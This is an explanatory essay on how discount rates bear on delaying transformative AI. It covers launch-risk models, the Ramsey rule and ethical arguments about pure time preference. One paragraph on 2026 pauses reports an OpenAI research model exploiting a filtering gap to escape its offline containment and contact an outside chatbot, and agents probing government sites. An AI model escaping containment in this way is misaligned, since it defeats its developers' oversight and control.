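# Discount Rates and the Verdict on Delaying Transformative AI

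## The decision to delay and the reasons for discounting

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to change the economy and human life at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It could raise incomes and cure diseases on an unprecedented scale, but some researchers believe it could also cause human extinction. Delaying it would postpone the benefits but give people more time to make the technology safe. Whether delay is worthwhile depends partly on the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit's value falls for each year it is delayed. Economists use discount rates to evaluate roads, vaccines and climate policies, whose costs and benefits fall in different years. For AI, the same method can support either a long delay or an immediate start, depending on the rate and what it is applied to.

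### Launch now, launch later or never launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when people should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He treats the launch as full deployment on a single chosen date. He acknowledges that real deployment may instead be a series of small advances, but he expects the main considerations to still apply.

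People have three options. They can launch now and accept today's launch risk, which is the probability that launching causes human extinction. They can launch later, after safety research has lowered that risk. If the risk were 10% today and each year of research removed a twentieth of what remained, it would be about 6% after ten years. Or they can never launch, which removes this risk but gives up the benefits for good. In practice, "never" and "much later" can be hard to tell apart. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

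While transformative AI is delayed, people go without the extra consumption it would have made possible and stay ill with diseases it might have cured, and many die. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. Even a successful launch would not save everyone, especially at first, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit on the deaths caused by delay. Humanity also stays exposed to other dangers, such as war and new bioweapons, that a safe superintelligence might help to contain.

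If humanity goes extinct, everyone alive loses the rest of their life, and everyone who would have been born afterwards never lives.

Bostrom compares the decision whether to launch to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient's chance of dying on any given day without the operation is small, but it accumulates. The operation may kill the patient or add many years of better health. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because declining to launch does not leave anyone safe. The surgical comparison works well for individuals, all of whom will die under present conditions, but less well for humanity as a whole, which replaces its members as they die and has no comparable prognosis.

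### Present value and the Ramsey rule

To weigh costs and benefits that fall in different years, economists convert each into its present value, the amount that would be worth just as much today. A benefit B that arrives in t years has, at a yearly discount rate r, the present value

B / (1 + r)^t

At a 3% discount rate, $100 in ten years is worth 100 / 1.03^10 today, or about $74. A stream of benefits is worth the sum of the present values of each year's benefit, so $100 at the end of each of the next three years is worth $97 + $94 + $92 = $283 today. Economists often write the discount factor as e^(−rt), which assumes continuous compounding and gives nearly the same answer at low rates.

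Part of the reason for counting later benefits for less goes back to a 1928 paper by Frank Ramsey on how much a society should save. Beard and Kaczmarek retell the puzzle behind it in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*. Resources that people leave alone tend to grow, as crops and investments do. Someone who did not mind when they enjoyed their resources might therefore always save a little longer, and would end up like a miser, rich but living in poverty. Ramsey's puzzle is resolved by the fact that extra goods matter less to a person the more they already have, so if the future is going to be richer, a dollar does more good now than it would later.

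The rule that economists have named after Ramsey, although the formula does not appear in his paper, combines this effect of growth with two other reasons for discounting:

r = ρ + h + ηg

Here r is the consumption discount rate, which applies to money and goods. Pure time preference, ρ, is the yearly rate at which welfare counts for less only because it comes later. Ramsey called discounting welfare this way "ethically indefensible", and philosophers and economists still disagree about it.

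The catastrophe hazard, h, is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that leaves nobody to receive future benefits. Many authors do not give it its own symbol. Beard and Kaczmarek write the rule as r = δ + ηg and include the hazard in δ. The economist Nicholas Stern did the same in his 2007 review of climate change, where δ consisted only of an assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year.

The last term, ηg, adjusts for growing incomes. Here g is the yearly growth rate of consumption per person, and the curvature, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich if η = 1, and a quarter as much if η = 2.

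For an ordinary case, take ρ = 1%, h = 0.1%, η = 1.5 and g = 2%. The growth term is 1.5 × 2% = 3%, so

r = 1% + 0.1% + 3% = 4.1%

Nearly three quarters of the discount rate comes from growth. A successful AI launch could change the growth rate, g, so a discount rate that suits a road or a dam may not suit AI.

Only background hazards belong in h. Beard and Kaczmarek, citing the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, argue that an extinction risk created by the decision itself should be counted directly, as the loss of all the welfare that extinction would prevent, and not included in the discount rate. Launch risk therefore enters the comparison once, as a probability attached to the launch, and does not also raise r. Bostrom similarly avoids double-counting individual deaths. His models already include each person's yearly chance of dying, so his discount rate excludes it, and the 3% that he calls a medium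 rate represents only pure time preference.

### Discounting welfare and discounting money

The growth term applies to money because a dollar buys less welfare for a richer person. It doesn't apply to welfare itself, so in the simplest case the welfare discount rate, d, is ρ + h, or 1.1% with the numbers above.

At 4.1%, $100 worth of goods thirty years from now has a present value of about $30, while at 1.1%, 100 units of welfare at that date have a present value of about 72. The difference comes from growth. After thirty years at 2%, people are 1.8 times as rich, and with η = 1.5 an extra dollar then does only 41% as much good as it does today. Multiplying 72 by 0.41 gives roughly 30 again.

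AI would deliver both kinds of benefit. Extra income should be discounted at the consumption rate, while additional years of life and relief from pain are closer to welfare. If an analyst applied 4.1% directly to life-years, 100 life-years gained thirty years from now would count as only 30 today, whereas the assumptions behind that rate imply 72. This mistake is easy to make because cost-benefit studies usually put a price on lives first and then discount the money. That procedure can still give the right answer if the price of a life-year rises at the rate ηg, which offsets the growth term. If the analyst holds the price constant, the procedure undervalues lives saved later.

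### Whose future is at stake

A discount rate determines how much later welfare counts, but not whose. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist matter. An impersonal view also counts everyone who may live later, including people whose existence depends on the decision. Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view in his 2026 paper and leaves the impersonal analysis for future work.

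The person-affecting and impersonal views disagree about how much is lost through delay as well as through extinction. On the person-affecting view, extinction deprives some eight billion people of the rest of their lives, which would last decades each under present conditions and perhaps far longer if AI can slow or reverse ageing. Someone who dies of cancer a year before a successful launch also misses those extra years, so deaths during the wait and deaths from a failed launch are the same kind of loss, and a long enough wait can be as bad as a considerable launch risk. On the impersonal view, other people replace those who die during the wait and go on to enjoy the benefits, whereas nobody does after extinction. Bostrom points out that he took this wider view in a 2003 paper, which showed that even very long delays can in theory be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

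Either view is compatible with any discount rate, but a high rate reduces the difference between them. It gives the welfare of distant generations so little weight that including it hardly changes the total.

### The length of the future and the length of the delay

A stream of one unit of welfare a year, discounted at 4%, has a present value of 20 units if it lasts forty years, 25 if it lasts a thousand years, and still 25 if it lasts a million. At 0.1%, the three values are 39, 632 and 1,000. At the higher rate, the loss of the entire human future is therefore only a quarter larger than the loss of the next forty years, while at the lower rate it is about 25 times as large.

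The discount rate also affects how much value a delay removes. The table below gives this loss as a share of the present value of AI's benefits, assuming that the benefits last equally long whenever they begin. The final column gives the number of deaths during each delay, using Bostrom's figure of 170,000 a day.

| Delay | Value lost at 0.1% | Value lost at 1% | Value lost at 4% | Deaths from all causes meanwhile |
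|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.9 million |
| 1 year | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.8% | 62 million |
| 10 years | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% | 620 million |
| 50 years | 4.9% | 39% | 86% | 3.1 billion |

The years between today and the earliest possible launch hardly matter when deciding whether to delay. If AI will be ready in three years, discounting to the present multiplies the value of launching then and the value of launching ten years later by the same factor, so the better option stays the better one. The factor does matter when comparing the benefits of AI with money that must be spent today, on safety research for instance, but the discount is modest for a near launch. Benefits three years away keep 89% of their value at a 4% discount rate and 97% at 1%.

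Recent forecasts put the technology close. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before this update, the most bullish of the forecasters had given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. They changed their minds because the evaluation group METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it has historically. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. An automated researcher would be only a step towards a launch, so the launch could come some years after these dates.

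The pauses so far have been short. On 20 September 2026, a research model at OpenAI found a gap in the filtering that was supposed to keep it offline and used it to contact an outside chatbot. OpenAI then suspended training, evaluations and tool use by its most capable models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days by the count in Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI's August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, had already announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning,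 a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it meant to deploy. The largest planned run of that kind remained on hold. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again.

These pauses interrupted training at one company, and it is unclear how much they delayed the first launch of transformative AI by anyone. Rivals may have carried on, and holding back a training run may cause a longer delay than the pause itself. Even if the September pause postponed the launch by its full 11 days, discounting at 4% would reduce the value of the benefits by only about an eighth of one per cent. For a delay of that length, the choice of discount rate matters much less than whether the engineers find and fix something dangerous.

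The prominent proposals for longer delays from late 2026 either set a condition for ending the delay or give no end date. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that US lawmakers unveiled a bill in September that would ban superintelligence permanently. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wants a pause until alignment and security have improved a lot. OpenAI's leaders wrote on 30 November that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, describes their plan as a set of limits that could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grows.

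A pause until AI is secure might last one year or thirty, and applying a discount rate to it means guessing which is closer. At 0.1% a year, the loss is 0.1% for a one-year pause and 3% for a thirty-year pause. At 4%, the loss is 4% for one year and 69% for thirty, so two people who agree on the rate and the danger can still disagree about the pause because they expect safety research to take different lengths of time.

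## How a discount rate trades years of delay against extinction risk

A ten-year delay that lowers launch risk from 10% to about 6% means people get the benefits of AI later but are more likely to get them. A very simple model is enough to find the discount rate above which the delay stops being worthwhile.

### The longest delay worth accepting

Suppose a successful launch brings one unit of welfare a year forever, extinction brings zero, and nothing before the launch counts. At a welfare discount rate d, compounded continuously, a successful launch is worth 1/d at the time of launch. That is 100 units at a rate of 1% and about 14 at 7%.

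A launch today at risk p0 succeeds with probability 1 − p0, so its expected value is

(1 − p0) / d

A launch in T years, when the risk has fallen to p1, has the present value

e^(−dT) × (1 − p1) / d

Delay is the better choice if the second amount is larger than the first. The 1/d cancels, and taking logarithms gives

T < (1/d) × ln((1 − p1) / (1 − p0))

The logarithm measures the proportional improvement in humanity's chance of surviving the launch. If the risk falls from 10% to 9%, the chance of survival rises from 90% to 91%, and ln(0.91/0.90) is 0.01105. Dividing 0.01105 by the discount rate gives the longest delay this improvement justifies.

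| Welfare discount rate (d) | Longest delay to cut launch risk from 10% to 9% | Longest delay to cut it from 10% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 58 days | 9 months |
| 3.5% | 115 days | 1.5 years |
| 1% | 1.1 years | 5.4 years |
| 0.1% | 11 years | 54 years |

The delay is inversely proportional to the rate, so lowering the rate from 7% to 0.1% makes the delay seventy times as long. Governments have used rates like the top two, but to discount money rather than welfare.

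In the ten-year example, the survival chance rises from 90% to 94%, and the logarithm is 0.044. At the welfare discount rate of 1.1% from the earlier example, this improvement justifies a wait of about four years. A ten-year wait is worthwhile only if d is below about 0.44%.

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a longer delay when the risk is high. Cutting the risk from 90% to 89% raises the chance of survival by a tenth, from 10% to 11%, and would justify a delay of 1.4 years even at a 7% discount rate. Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly kill everyone therefore has reason to wait a long time for a small improvement, apart from any views about discounting.

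### When life before launch is worth something

Life before the launch clearly has value, contrary to the assumption that nothing before it counts. Let w be the value of a year of life before launch divided by the value of a year after a successful launch. Then w is 0.5 if life after launch would be twice as good, and 0.8 if it would be only a quarter better.

Now consider putting off the launch by one more year. During that year people get w, whereas launching would have given them one unit with probability 1 − p, so the year costs 1 − p − w. In return the launch risk falls a little, and each percentage point of that fall preserves a hundredth of a future worth 1/d. Waiting pays if the fall in risk, multiplied by 1/d, exceeds the cost of the year. Put differently, waiting pays while launch risk falls each year by more than

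d × (1 − p − w)

This is exact in continuous time and a close approximation for a single year. The same reasoning extends the formula for longer delays, in which w is simply subtracted from both survival chances:

T < (1/d) × ln((1 − p1 − w) / (1 − p0 − w))

With a launch risk p of 10% and a discount rate of 3.5%, the risk must fall by 3.15 percentage points a year to justify waiting if life before launch is worth nothing. The required fall is smaller if w, the value of life before launch as a fraction of its value afterwards, is higher. It is 1.4 points if w is 0.5 and about a third of a point if w is 0.8. This holds at any positive discount rate, because the rate multiplies what people give up by waiting, and they give up little if they are already nearly as well off as they would expect to be after launch. They give up nothing once w reaches 1 − p, which is 0.9 in this example. Above that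 level, launching at this risk is worse than never launching, whatever the discount rate.

For the ten-year wait that cuts the risk from 10% to 6%, the highest acceptable discount rate rises from 0.44% to about 0.96% if w is 0.5, and to about 3.4% if w is 0.8. An economist who rejected the wait using a 1.1% rate might have to accept it after deciding that present life is better than the first calculation assumed.

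The value of w is hard to determine, partly because it depends on whose welfare counts. For people alive today, w could reasonably be 0.5, which means that the quality of life doubles after launch, a difference Bostrom treats as small. If the total welfare of everyone who might live after a successful launch counts, w could be close to zero. Ord notes in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* that the galaxy has more than 100 billion planets and that the future could be vastly more valuable at any one time than the present, though people disagree about how much size matters. Beyond a certain point, a better future makes almost no further difference to the timing. If the future is a thousand times as good as the present, w is 0.001, and if it is a million times as good, w is 0.000001. Both are practically zero, so the required fall in risk stays at about d(1 − p).

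### How long to wait

When w is zero, the condition is a case of a rule that Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, find in economics, evolutionary biology and machine learning. An agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and act when the two rates are equal. Here the reward is the chance of surviving the launch, and its annual growth rate is the year's fall in risk divided by 1 − p. They show that if both rates are constant, the agent should either act at once or wait for ever. But a chance of survival cannot exceed 100%, so its growth must eventually slow, and the wait ends under any constant positive discount rate.

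To find when, suppose that waiting lowers launch risk at a continuous rate s, so that each year removes the same fraction of what remains. The yearly fall in risk is then s × p, and setting it equal to d(1 − p − w) gives the risk at which waiting stops paying:

p = d(1 − w) / (s + d)

The table gives the best delay when the starting risk is 10% and safety progress is 10% a year, which lowers the risk to just over 9% after the first year.

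| Welfare discount rate (d) | Life before launch worth nothing (w = 0) | Worth half as much (w = 0.5) | Worth four fifths as much (w = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | launch now | launch now | 1.9 years |
| 3.5% | launch now | launch now | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 1 year | 7.9 years | 17 years |
| 0.1% | 23 years | 30 years | 39 years |

At a 1% discount rate, disagreement about the quality of present life shifts the best launch date by up to sixteen years. At 0.1%, the delay is long in every column, because a low rate gives so much weight to the distant future that almost any steady reduction in risk is worth waiting for until very little risk is left.

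The entry for 0.1% and w = 0 also follows from an earlier model, but for a different reason. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) leaves out pure time preference and ignores the value of life before launch. Waiting is bad only because humanity might go extinct from some other cause in the meantime, so d is just the catastrophe hazard. If that hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the risk has dropped to about 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

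Binder also points out that the hazard depends on who is deciding. A government that fears destruction in a nuclear war faces a higher yearly hazard than humanity does, so by the same formula it should launch at a higher risk. At a hazard of 1% a year, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9%. Sharing a safety technique could then backfire by making the launch safe enough for such a government while humanity as a whole would still do better to wait.

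### Ten million years for one percentage point

The longest delay in the tables so far is 54 years. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom claimed that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently destroy humanity's potential. He meant a delay in settling the stars, whose energy goes to waste every second that nobody uses it. From a utilitarian standpoint this waste is enormous, but he argued that reducing existential risk matters far more than haste.

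With w at zero, the delay formula gives the discount rate at which cutting extinction risk from 10% to 9% would justify Bostrom's delay of 10 million years. That rate is 0.01105 divided by 10 million, or about 1.1 in a billion a year. At 0.1% a year, which most economists would call very low, the same cut justifies a delay of 11 years, roughly a millionth of what Bostrom claimed.

Removing pure time preference does not bring the rate down that far, because a catastrophe hazard remains. Ord reports in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* that the fossil record suggests a natural extinction risk below 1 in 1,000 per century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. If the hazard stayed at that ceiling forever, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 1,100 years. If the hazard instead implied the lifespan of a typical mammal species, about a million years, the justified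 delay would be about 11,000 years. Both delays are far longer than any pause under discussion, but shorter than 10 million years.

Bostrom instead gives later welfare full weight and assumes that a civilisation that gets through its dangerous period could last as long as the galaxies, which is billions of years. Delay then removes years from the end of a long but finite future. If that future ends on a fixed date a billion years away, a delay of 10 million years loses 1% of it, whereas a cut in existential risk from 10% to 9% raises its expected value by 1.1%. That cut must be net of any chance of extinction during the 10 million years of delay.

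Ord generalizes the undiscounted comparison. If humanity spends most of its future at a high plateau, bringing progress forward beats reducing existential risk roughly when the time gained, as a share of humanity's whole future, exceeds the proportional gain in the chance of survival. Raising that chance from 80% to 81% is a gain of 1.25%, so if humanity would otherwise last a million years, the increase is worth as much as bringing progress forward by 12,500 years. The loss from delay is smaller still in *The precipice* (Ord, 2020). Galaxies recede beyond humanity's reach each year, but this loses only about one part in five billion of what humanity could ever attain. Using that figure as d in the delay formula would make a percentage point worth some 55 million years.

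This assumes that the end of humanity has a fixed date, such as the death of the sun. Ord also considers the case where progress itself brings the end closer, for instance through a technology that destroys its inventors soon after they discover it. Delaying all progress by a year would then delay the end by a year too, so humanity would lose nothing and gain one more year at the present quality of life. Without discounting, a year's delay loses 1 − w if the end date is fixed and gains w if it moves. Even a delay that does nothing for safety is therefore a net gain if the chance of a fixed end date is less than w. In Ord's example, final years are ten times as good as present ones, so w is 0.1 and advancing progress is worthwhile if the chance of a fixed date is more than 10%.

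The discounted model hides this question because its stream of benefits never ends. Launching later removes no years from that stream, so when w is zero, delay reduces value only because everything arrives later or because humanity may not survive the wait. Where pure time preference makes up most of d, as in the 1.1% example, nearly all of the loss comes from everything arriving later. Ord finds it troubling to base the case for progress on pure time preference, which could favour getting good things sooner even when people get fewer of them in total.

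### The discount rate behind a judgment about delay

Some people find it easier to judge the exchange directly than to choose a discount rate. One participant in an online debate about pausing AI put it at about 0.1% of existential risk per year of delay, meaning that a year's wait is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Setting that figure equal to d(1 − p − w) gives the implied discount rate. At a launch risk of 10%, the rate is 0.11% if life before launch is worth nothing (w = 0), 0.25% if w is 0.5, and 1% if w is 0.8. The same judgment about delay is thus compatible with a ninefold range of discount rates, so it reveals little about a person's patience unless we also know how good they think present life is.

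Even then, the rate need not reflect impatience. The same participant was thinking mostly of shocks such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, after which people might develop AI under worse governance. The figure dropped to 0.002% when the participant set those shocks aside and counted only deaths during the wait, which would mean that about 98% of the implied rate comes from the shocks. Another participant doubted that any government would knowingly accept a 0.1% chance of extinction to get AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse a figure closer to 0.01%.

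The two participants' figures are personal guesses, but they offer a check on higher discount rates. Anyone who applies a 3.5% rate to welfare and thinks life after launch would be twice as good would have to refuse a year's delay unless it removed at least 1.4 percentage points of extinction risk, 14 times the larger of the two figures. Many people who would accept the 3.5% rate without much thought might balk at that requirement.

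### Changing benefits, gradual development and longer lives

When w is zero, the formula does not require constant benefits. Even if the benefits grow, fluctuate or eventually stop, a delay still multiplies their value by e^(−dT), provided that the same sequence follows whenever the launch takes place. Constancy does matter when w is above zero, meaning that life before launch counts. If life keeps improving for centuries after the launch, w must compare a present year with an average over that whole period. It then depends on d, because a lower discount rate gives more weight to the later, better years and so lowers w. Ordinary progress during the wait raises w, which reduces the loss from further delay.

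Assuming a single launch date is a more serious simplification, since systems can be dangerous before anyone fully deploys them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) spreads the risk over 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Running the current model carries some risk every month, and each advance to a stronger model adds more. A pause prevents the risk from new advances but not the risk from running the current model. A month's pause therefore lowers the total risk only if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the risk still ahead, exceeds the risk of running the current model for that month.

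Gan fits the model to judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which puts the probability of catastrophe at 75% if development goes ahead at full speed. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control, which may or may not involve extinction. In the fitted model, a twelve-month pause at the start lowers that probability to 40%. If loss of control is as bad as extinction, the chance of a good outcome rises from 25% to 60%, and the delay formula would justify waiting more than twelve years at a 7% discount rate, far longer than the one-year pause. For anyone who accepts those inputs, the choice of discount rate hardly matters. The weak point is the productivity of safety research, which, as Gan stresses, nobody has measured.

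The timing of the pause matters too, and a model with one launch date cannot represent it. In Gan's scenario, the benefit of an extra month of pause shrinks as development proceeds and disappears shortly before month 16, when the current model is already dangerous and new knowledge can reduce little of the danger still ahead. Pausing after that raises the risk, and a lower discount rate does not change that. But if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then, a year-long pause does the most good when it starts in month 9, leaving a 27% risk instead of the 30% that would remain after pausing at the beginning.

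In the simple model, AI doesn't lengthen anyone's life. The stream of welfare continues regardless of who receives it, so a person's death a year before the launch doesn't reduce the welfare the model counts. For people alive today, a successful launch might add centuries of life. Most of those years would be far in the future, so a higher discount rate can lengthen the best delay in Bostrom's 2026 model.

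## Whether later welfare should count for less

Pure time preference, ρ, makes up most of the welfare discount rate in the 1.1% example, and the catastrophe hazard makes up the rest. No measurement can settle what ρ should be, because ρ expresses a judgment about how much to care about people at different times. Most philosophers who have written on it think it should be zero. Economists are divided, and several of their reasons for a positive rate support something other than a constant yearly discount.

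### The case for counting all times equally

The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that, from a universal point of view, the date at which a person lives makes no difference to the value of their happiness. He did allow that our effects on later people are less certain. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) attributed people's habit of discounting later welfare to "the weakness of the imagination".

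Both claims rest on the principle that a moral judgment may treat people differently only because of a morally relevant difference between them. Being richer is arguably such a difference, but being born later is not. John Rawls, a critic of utilitarianism, also rejected pure time preference, so the objection does not depend on adding up happiness as utilitarians do.

Even a modest discount rate has drastic effects when it compounds over centuries. At 1.5% a year, one unit of welfare today counts for as much as 1,710 units in 500 years, or about three million in 1,000 years. A planner using that rate would let 1,700 people die in 2526 to save one person now. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit considered the same trade-off from the later person's perspective, imagining someone who learns at 21 that they must soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once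 wanted more dessert.

Discounting also affects people who are already alive, because generations overlap, as the economist John Quiggin argues in *"Future generations" are already here* (Crooked Timber, 2012). If a planner discounts each generation's welfare at 3% a year according to when its members were born, people now over 50 count about twice as much as their own children. Few people who accept a 3% rate for the distant future would accept that ranking within a family.

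If ρ is zero and the hazard is 0.1%, delaying AI by a year reduces the value of its later benefits so little that a small improvement in safety makes up for the loss.

### Respect for people's own impatience

Most people would rather have a pleasure sooner than later, and some economists think public policy should respect that preference. Beard and Kaczmarek trace this approach to Ramsey's analysis of interest rates. The long-term rate depends on the "marginal saver", someone who is just indifferent between saving and borrowing, and that person may well be impatient.

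Cowen's Marginal Revolution post *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) argues that if what matters is satisfying people's preferences, impatience counts even if it is irrational, just as a fan's attachment to the New York Knicks counts. But this only justifies discounting within a single life. Someone who would benefit from AI in 2200 has expressed no wish to give up that benefit so that somebody else can have a smaller one in 2040.

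Respect for people's preferences supports a positive ρ mainly on the person-affecting view, where the people who wait for AI's benefits are the same people who would enjoy them. It gives little reason to discount the welfare of later generations.

A planner might accept people's impatience about their own lives but discount less between generations. Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (2023) shows that, under standard assumptions, the more such a planner cares about the future, the less they care about the elderly. Suppose incomes are constant, people discount their own later consumption at 3% a year, and the planner discounts between generations at 2%. Give a 20-year-old's consumption today a weight of 1. By that person's own preferences, their consumption at age 80 has a weight of 0.17. The planner counts an 80-year-old's consumption today 3.3 times as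 much as an 80-year-old's in sixty years, so today's 80-year-old gets a weight of only 0.55.

This matters for AI because old people are the most likely to die during a delay. For a planner of this kind, lowering the discount rate between generations favours delay because it gives more weight to the future that a safer launch would protect and less to the people who would lose most by waiting.

### The argument from excessive sacrifice

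In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, Arrow (1995) finds the principle of equal treatment reasonable but rejects the saving it would require. In his model, each unit of capital always yields the same output, and with no pure time preference the best policy is to save a fraction 1/η of all income, where η is the curvature from the Ramsey rule. The estimates he had put η at 1.5 or less, so people would have to save at least two thirds of their income. He calls this an "unacceptable strain on the present generation" and tentatively proposes a ρ of about 1%.

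Ramsey had faced the same difficulty. In his example, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300, and he conceded that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

Arrow's 1% does not do much to relieve the strain. With pure time preference, the best saving rate in this economy becomes

(α − ρ) / (ηα)

where α is the yearly return on capital. If α is 5% and η is 1.5, a ρ of 1% lowers the saving rate from 67% to 53%. Bringing it down to 20% would take a ρ of 3.5%, at which one death today would outweigh tens of millions of deaths in 500 years. Anyone who finds the original sacrifice unacceptable would probably find 53% unacceptable too.

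Parfit replied that the objection is really about how much one generation can be required to give up. If so, we can limit the sacrifice required and still count later welfare in full. Discounting would also excuse people from preventing distant harms even when prevention required little sacrifice.

A limit and a discount rate can lead to different verdicts on delaying AI. Someone who accepts a limit might refuse a fifty-year delay, however much safer it made the launch, because billions of people would die in the meantime without the treatments AI could have brought. But the same person would have no reason to refuse a six-month pause that gave future generations a better chance of existing. A discount rate high enough to rule out the fifty-year delay could also rule out the six-month pause.

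### Kin and contemporaries

Ramsey was less severe among friends. He once told a Cambridge discussion society that distant things looked smaller to him in time as well as in space, and that the eventual death of everything had almost no present value for him. Many people feel similarly about their families, caring more about their children than about their great-grandchildren, and hardly at all about descendants five centuries away.

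Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, examines whether partiality towards nearer generations can justify pure time preference, an idea he calls discounting for kinship. A parent who puts their own child first does not think other children have a lower moral status, and a generation could likewise favour the next one without thinking later people are worth less.

One difficulty is that most people alive in 2100 will be strangers to any particular person today. Mogensen answers that some decisions, such as those about risks from artificial intelligence, belong to the world community as a whole. He imagines two parents from different families who can act only together, and who can save two of three drowning people. One is the first parent's child, another is the second parent's child, and the third is a stranger to both. Together the parents have most reason to save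 their two children, although neither has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger. In the same way, everyone now alive may together have a special reason to care about the next generation, which consists of their children.

But kinship cannot justify a constant discount rate. Parfit observed that people owe some concern even to strangers, and should not care less about their own descendants than about strangers alive today. Discounting at 1.5% for 500 years would break this rule unless people also valued one of their own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive clan loyalty. He suggests that, apart from discounting for the risk of extinction, the weight on later welfare should never fall below about 1/500.

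That floor greatly lengthens the AI delay that can be justified. Suppose concern falls by 1.5% a year until it reaches 1/500, after a little over four centuries, and then stays there. Suppose also that humanity keeps its present size and lasts a million years with no other risk of extinction. About 97% of the total weight then falls on people who live after those first four centuries. If life before launch is worth nothing, cutting launch risk from 10% to 9% would justify a delay of about 28 years, compared with nine months at a constant discount rate of 1.5%. Kinship therefore supports an early launch much less strongly than the constant rate it is supposed to justify.

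Beard and Kaczmarek add a different reason for favouring contemporaries, based on who can help whom. They imagine injured miners trapped in two shafts, A and B, joined by a tunnel passable only from A to B. Miners in B can get help from either shaft, but miners in A can get it only from their own, so able miners in A should give priority to the injured there. Likewise, only people alive now can help people alive now, while future people will have their own contemporaries to help them.

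This is a plausible reason to leave some future problems to future people, but it does not apply to extinction, which would leave nobody to solve them. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that preferring present welfare probably does not weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

### Ignorance of the far future

Nobody knows what people will need in 2500, or whether anything done today will still affect them. Sidgwick accepted only this kind of uncertainty as a reason to give later welfare less weight. A yearly discount represents this uncertainty poorly, because confidence does not fall at a steady rate. Following Cowen and Parfit, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* points out that many predictions are more likely to be true of the further future than of the near future. For example, the prediction that medicine will have cured most cancers is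 safer for 2150 than for 2030.

The alternative is to weight each outcome by its probability without discounting the welfare itself. If a benefit has a 30% chance of reaching people in 2150, it counts for 30% of its full value, and if better evidence raises the chance to 60%, it counts for twice as much. A fixed discount rate does not change with the evidence. The chance that nobody will be alive to benefit is also a probability, and h already includes it.

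Beard and Kaczmarek think there may still be reason to discount uncertain welfare by more or less than its probability implies. People who dislike risk, or who distrust their own estimates, might discount it by more. Others might discount it by less because they care especially about getting things right in the futures where humanity survives. Since the adjustment could go in either direction, it is not a general argument for a positive ρ.

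Two parameters already cover most of the uncertainty in the launch decision. The launch risk, p, covers doubt about whether the system is safe, and w, the value of life before launch relative to life after it, covers doubt about how good life would be afterwards. An analyst who also raised ρ because the consequences of AI are hard to foresee would count the same doubt twice.

### What surveyed experts choose

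In *Discounting Disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) asked over 200 experts to recommend a discount rate for long-term public projects and give their views on its components. Opinion varied especially widely on pure time preference. The most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5% and the mean was 1.1%, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How much do the experts wish to discount the future by?* (2018). A mean more than twice the median implies that a minority chose much higher rates.

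The table shows what these answers imply in the simple launch model, with a catastrophe hazard of 0.1%, a starting launch risk of 10%, safety progress of 10% a year, and life after launch twice as good as life before it.

| Pure time preference (ρ) | Place in the survey | Weight of welfare 500 years from now, from ρ alone | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | most common answer | 1 | 30 years |
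| 0.5% | median | 1/12 | 13 years |
| 1.1% | mean | 1/240 | 6 years |

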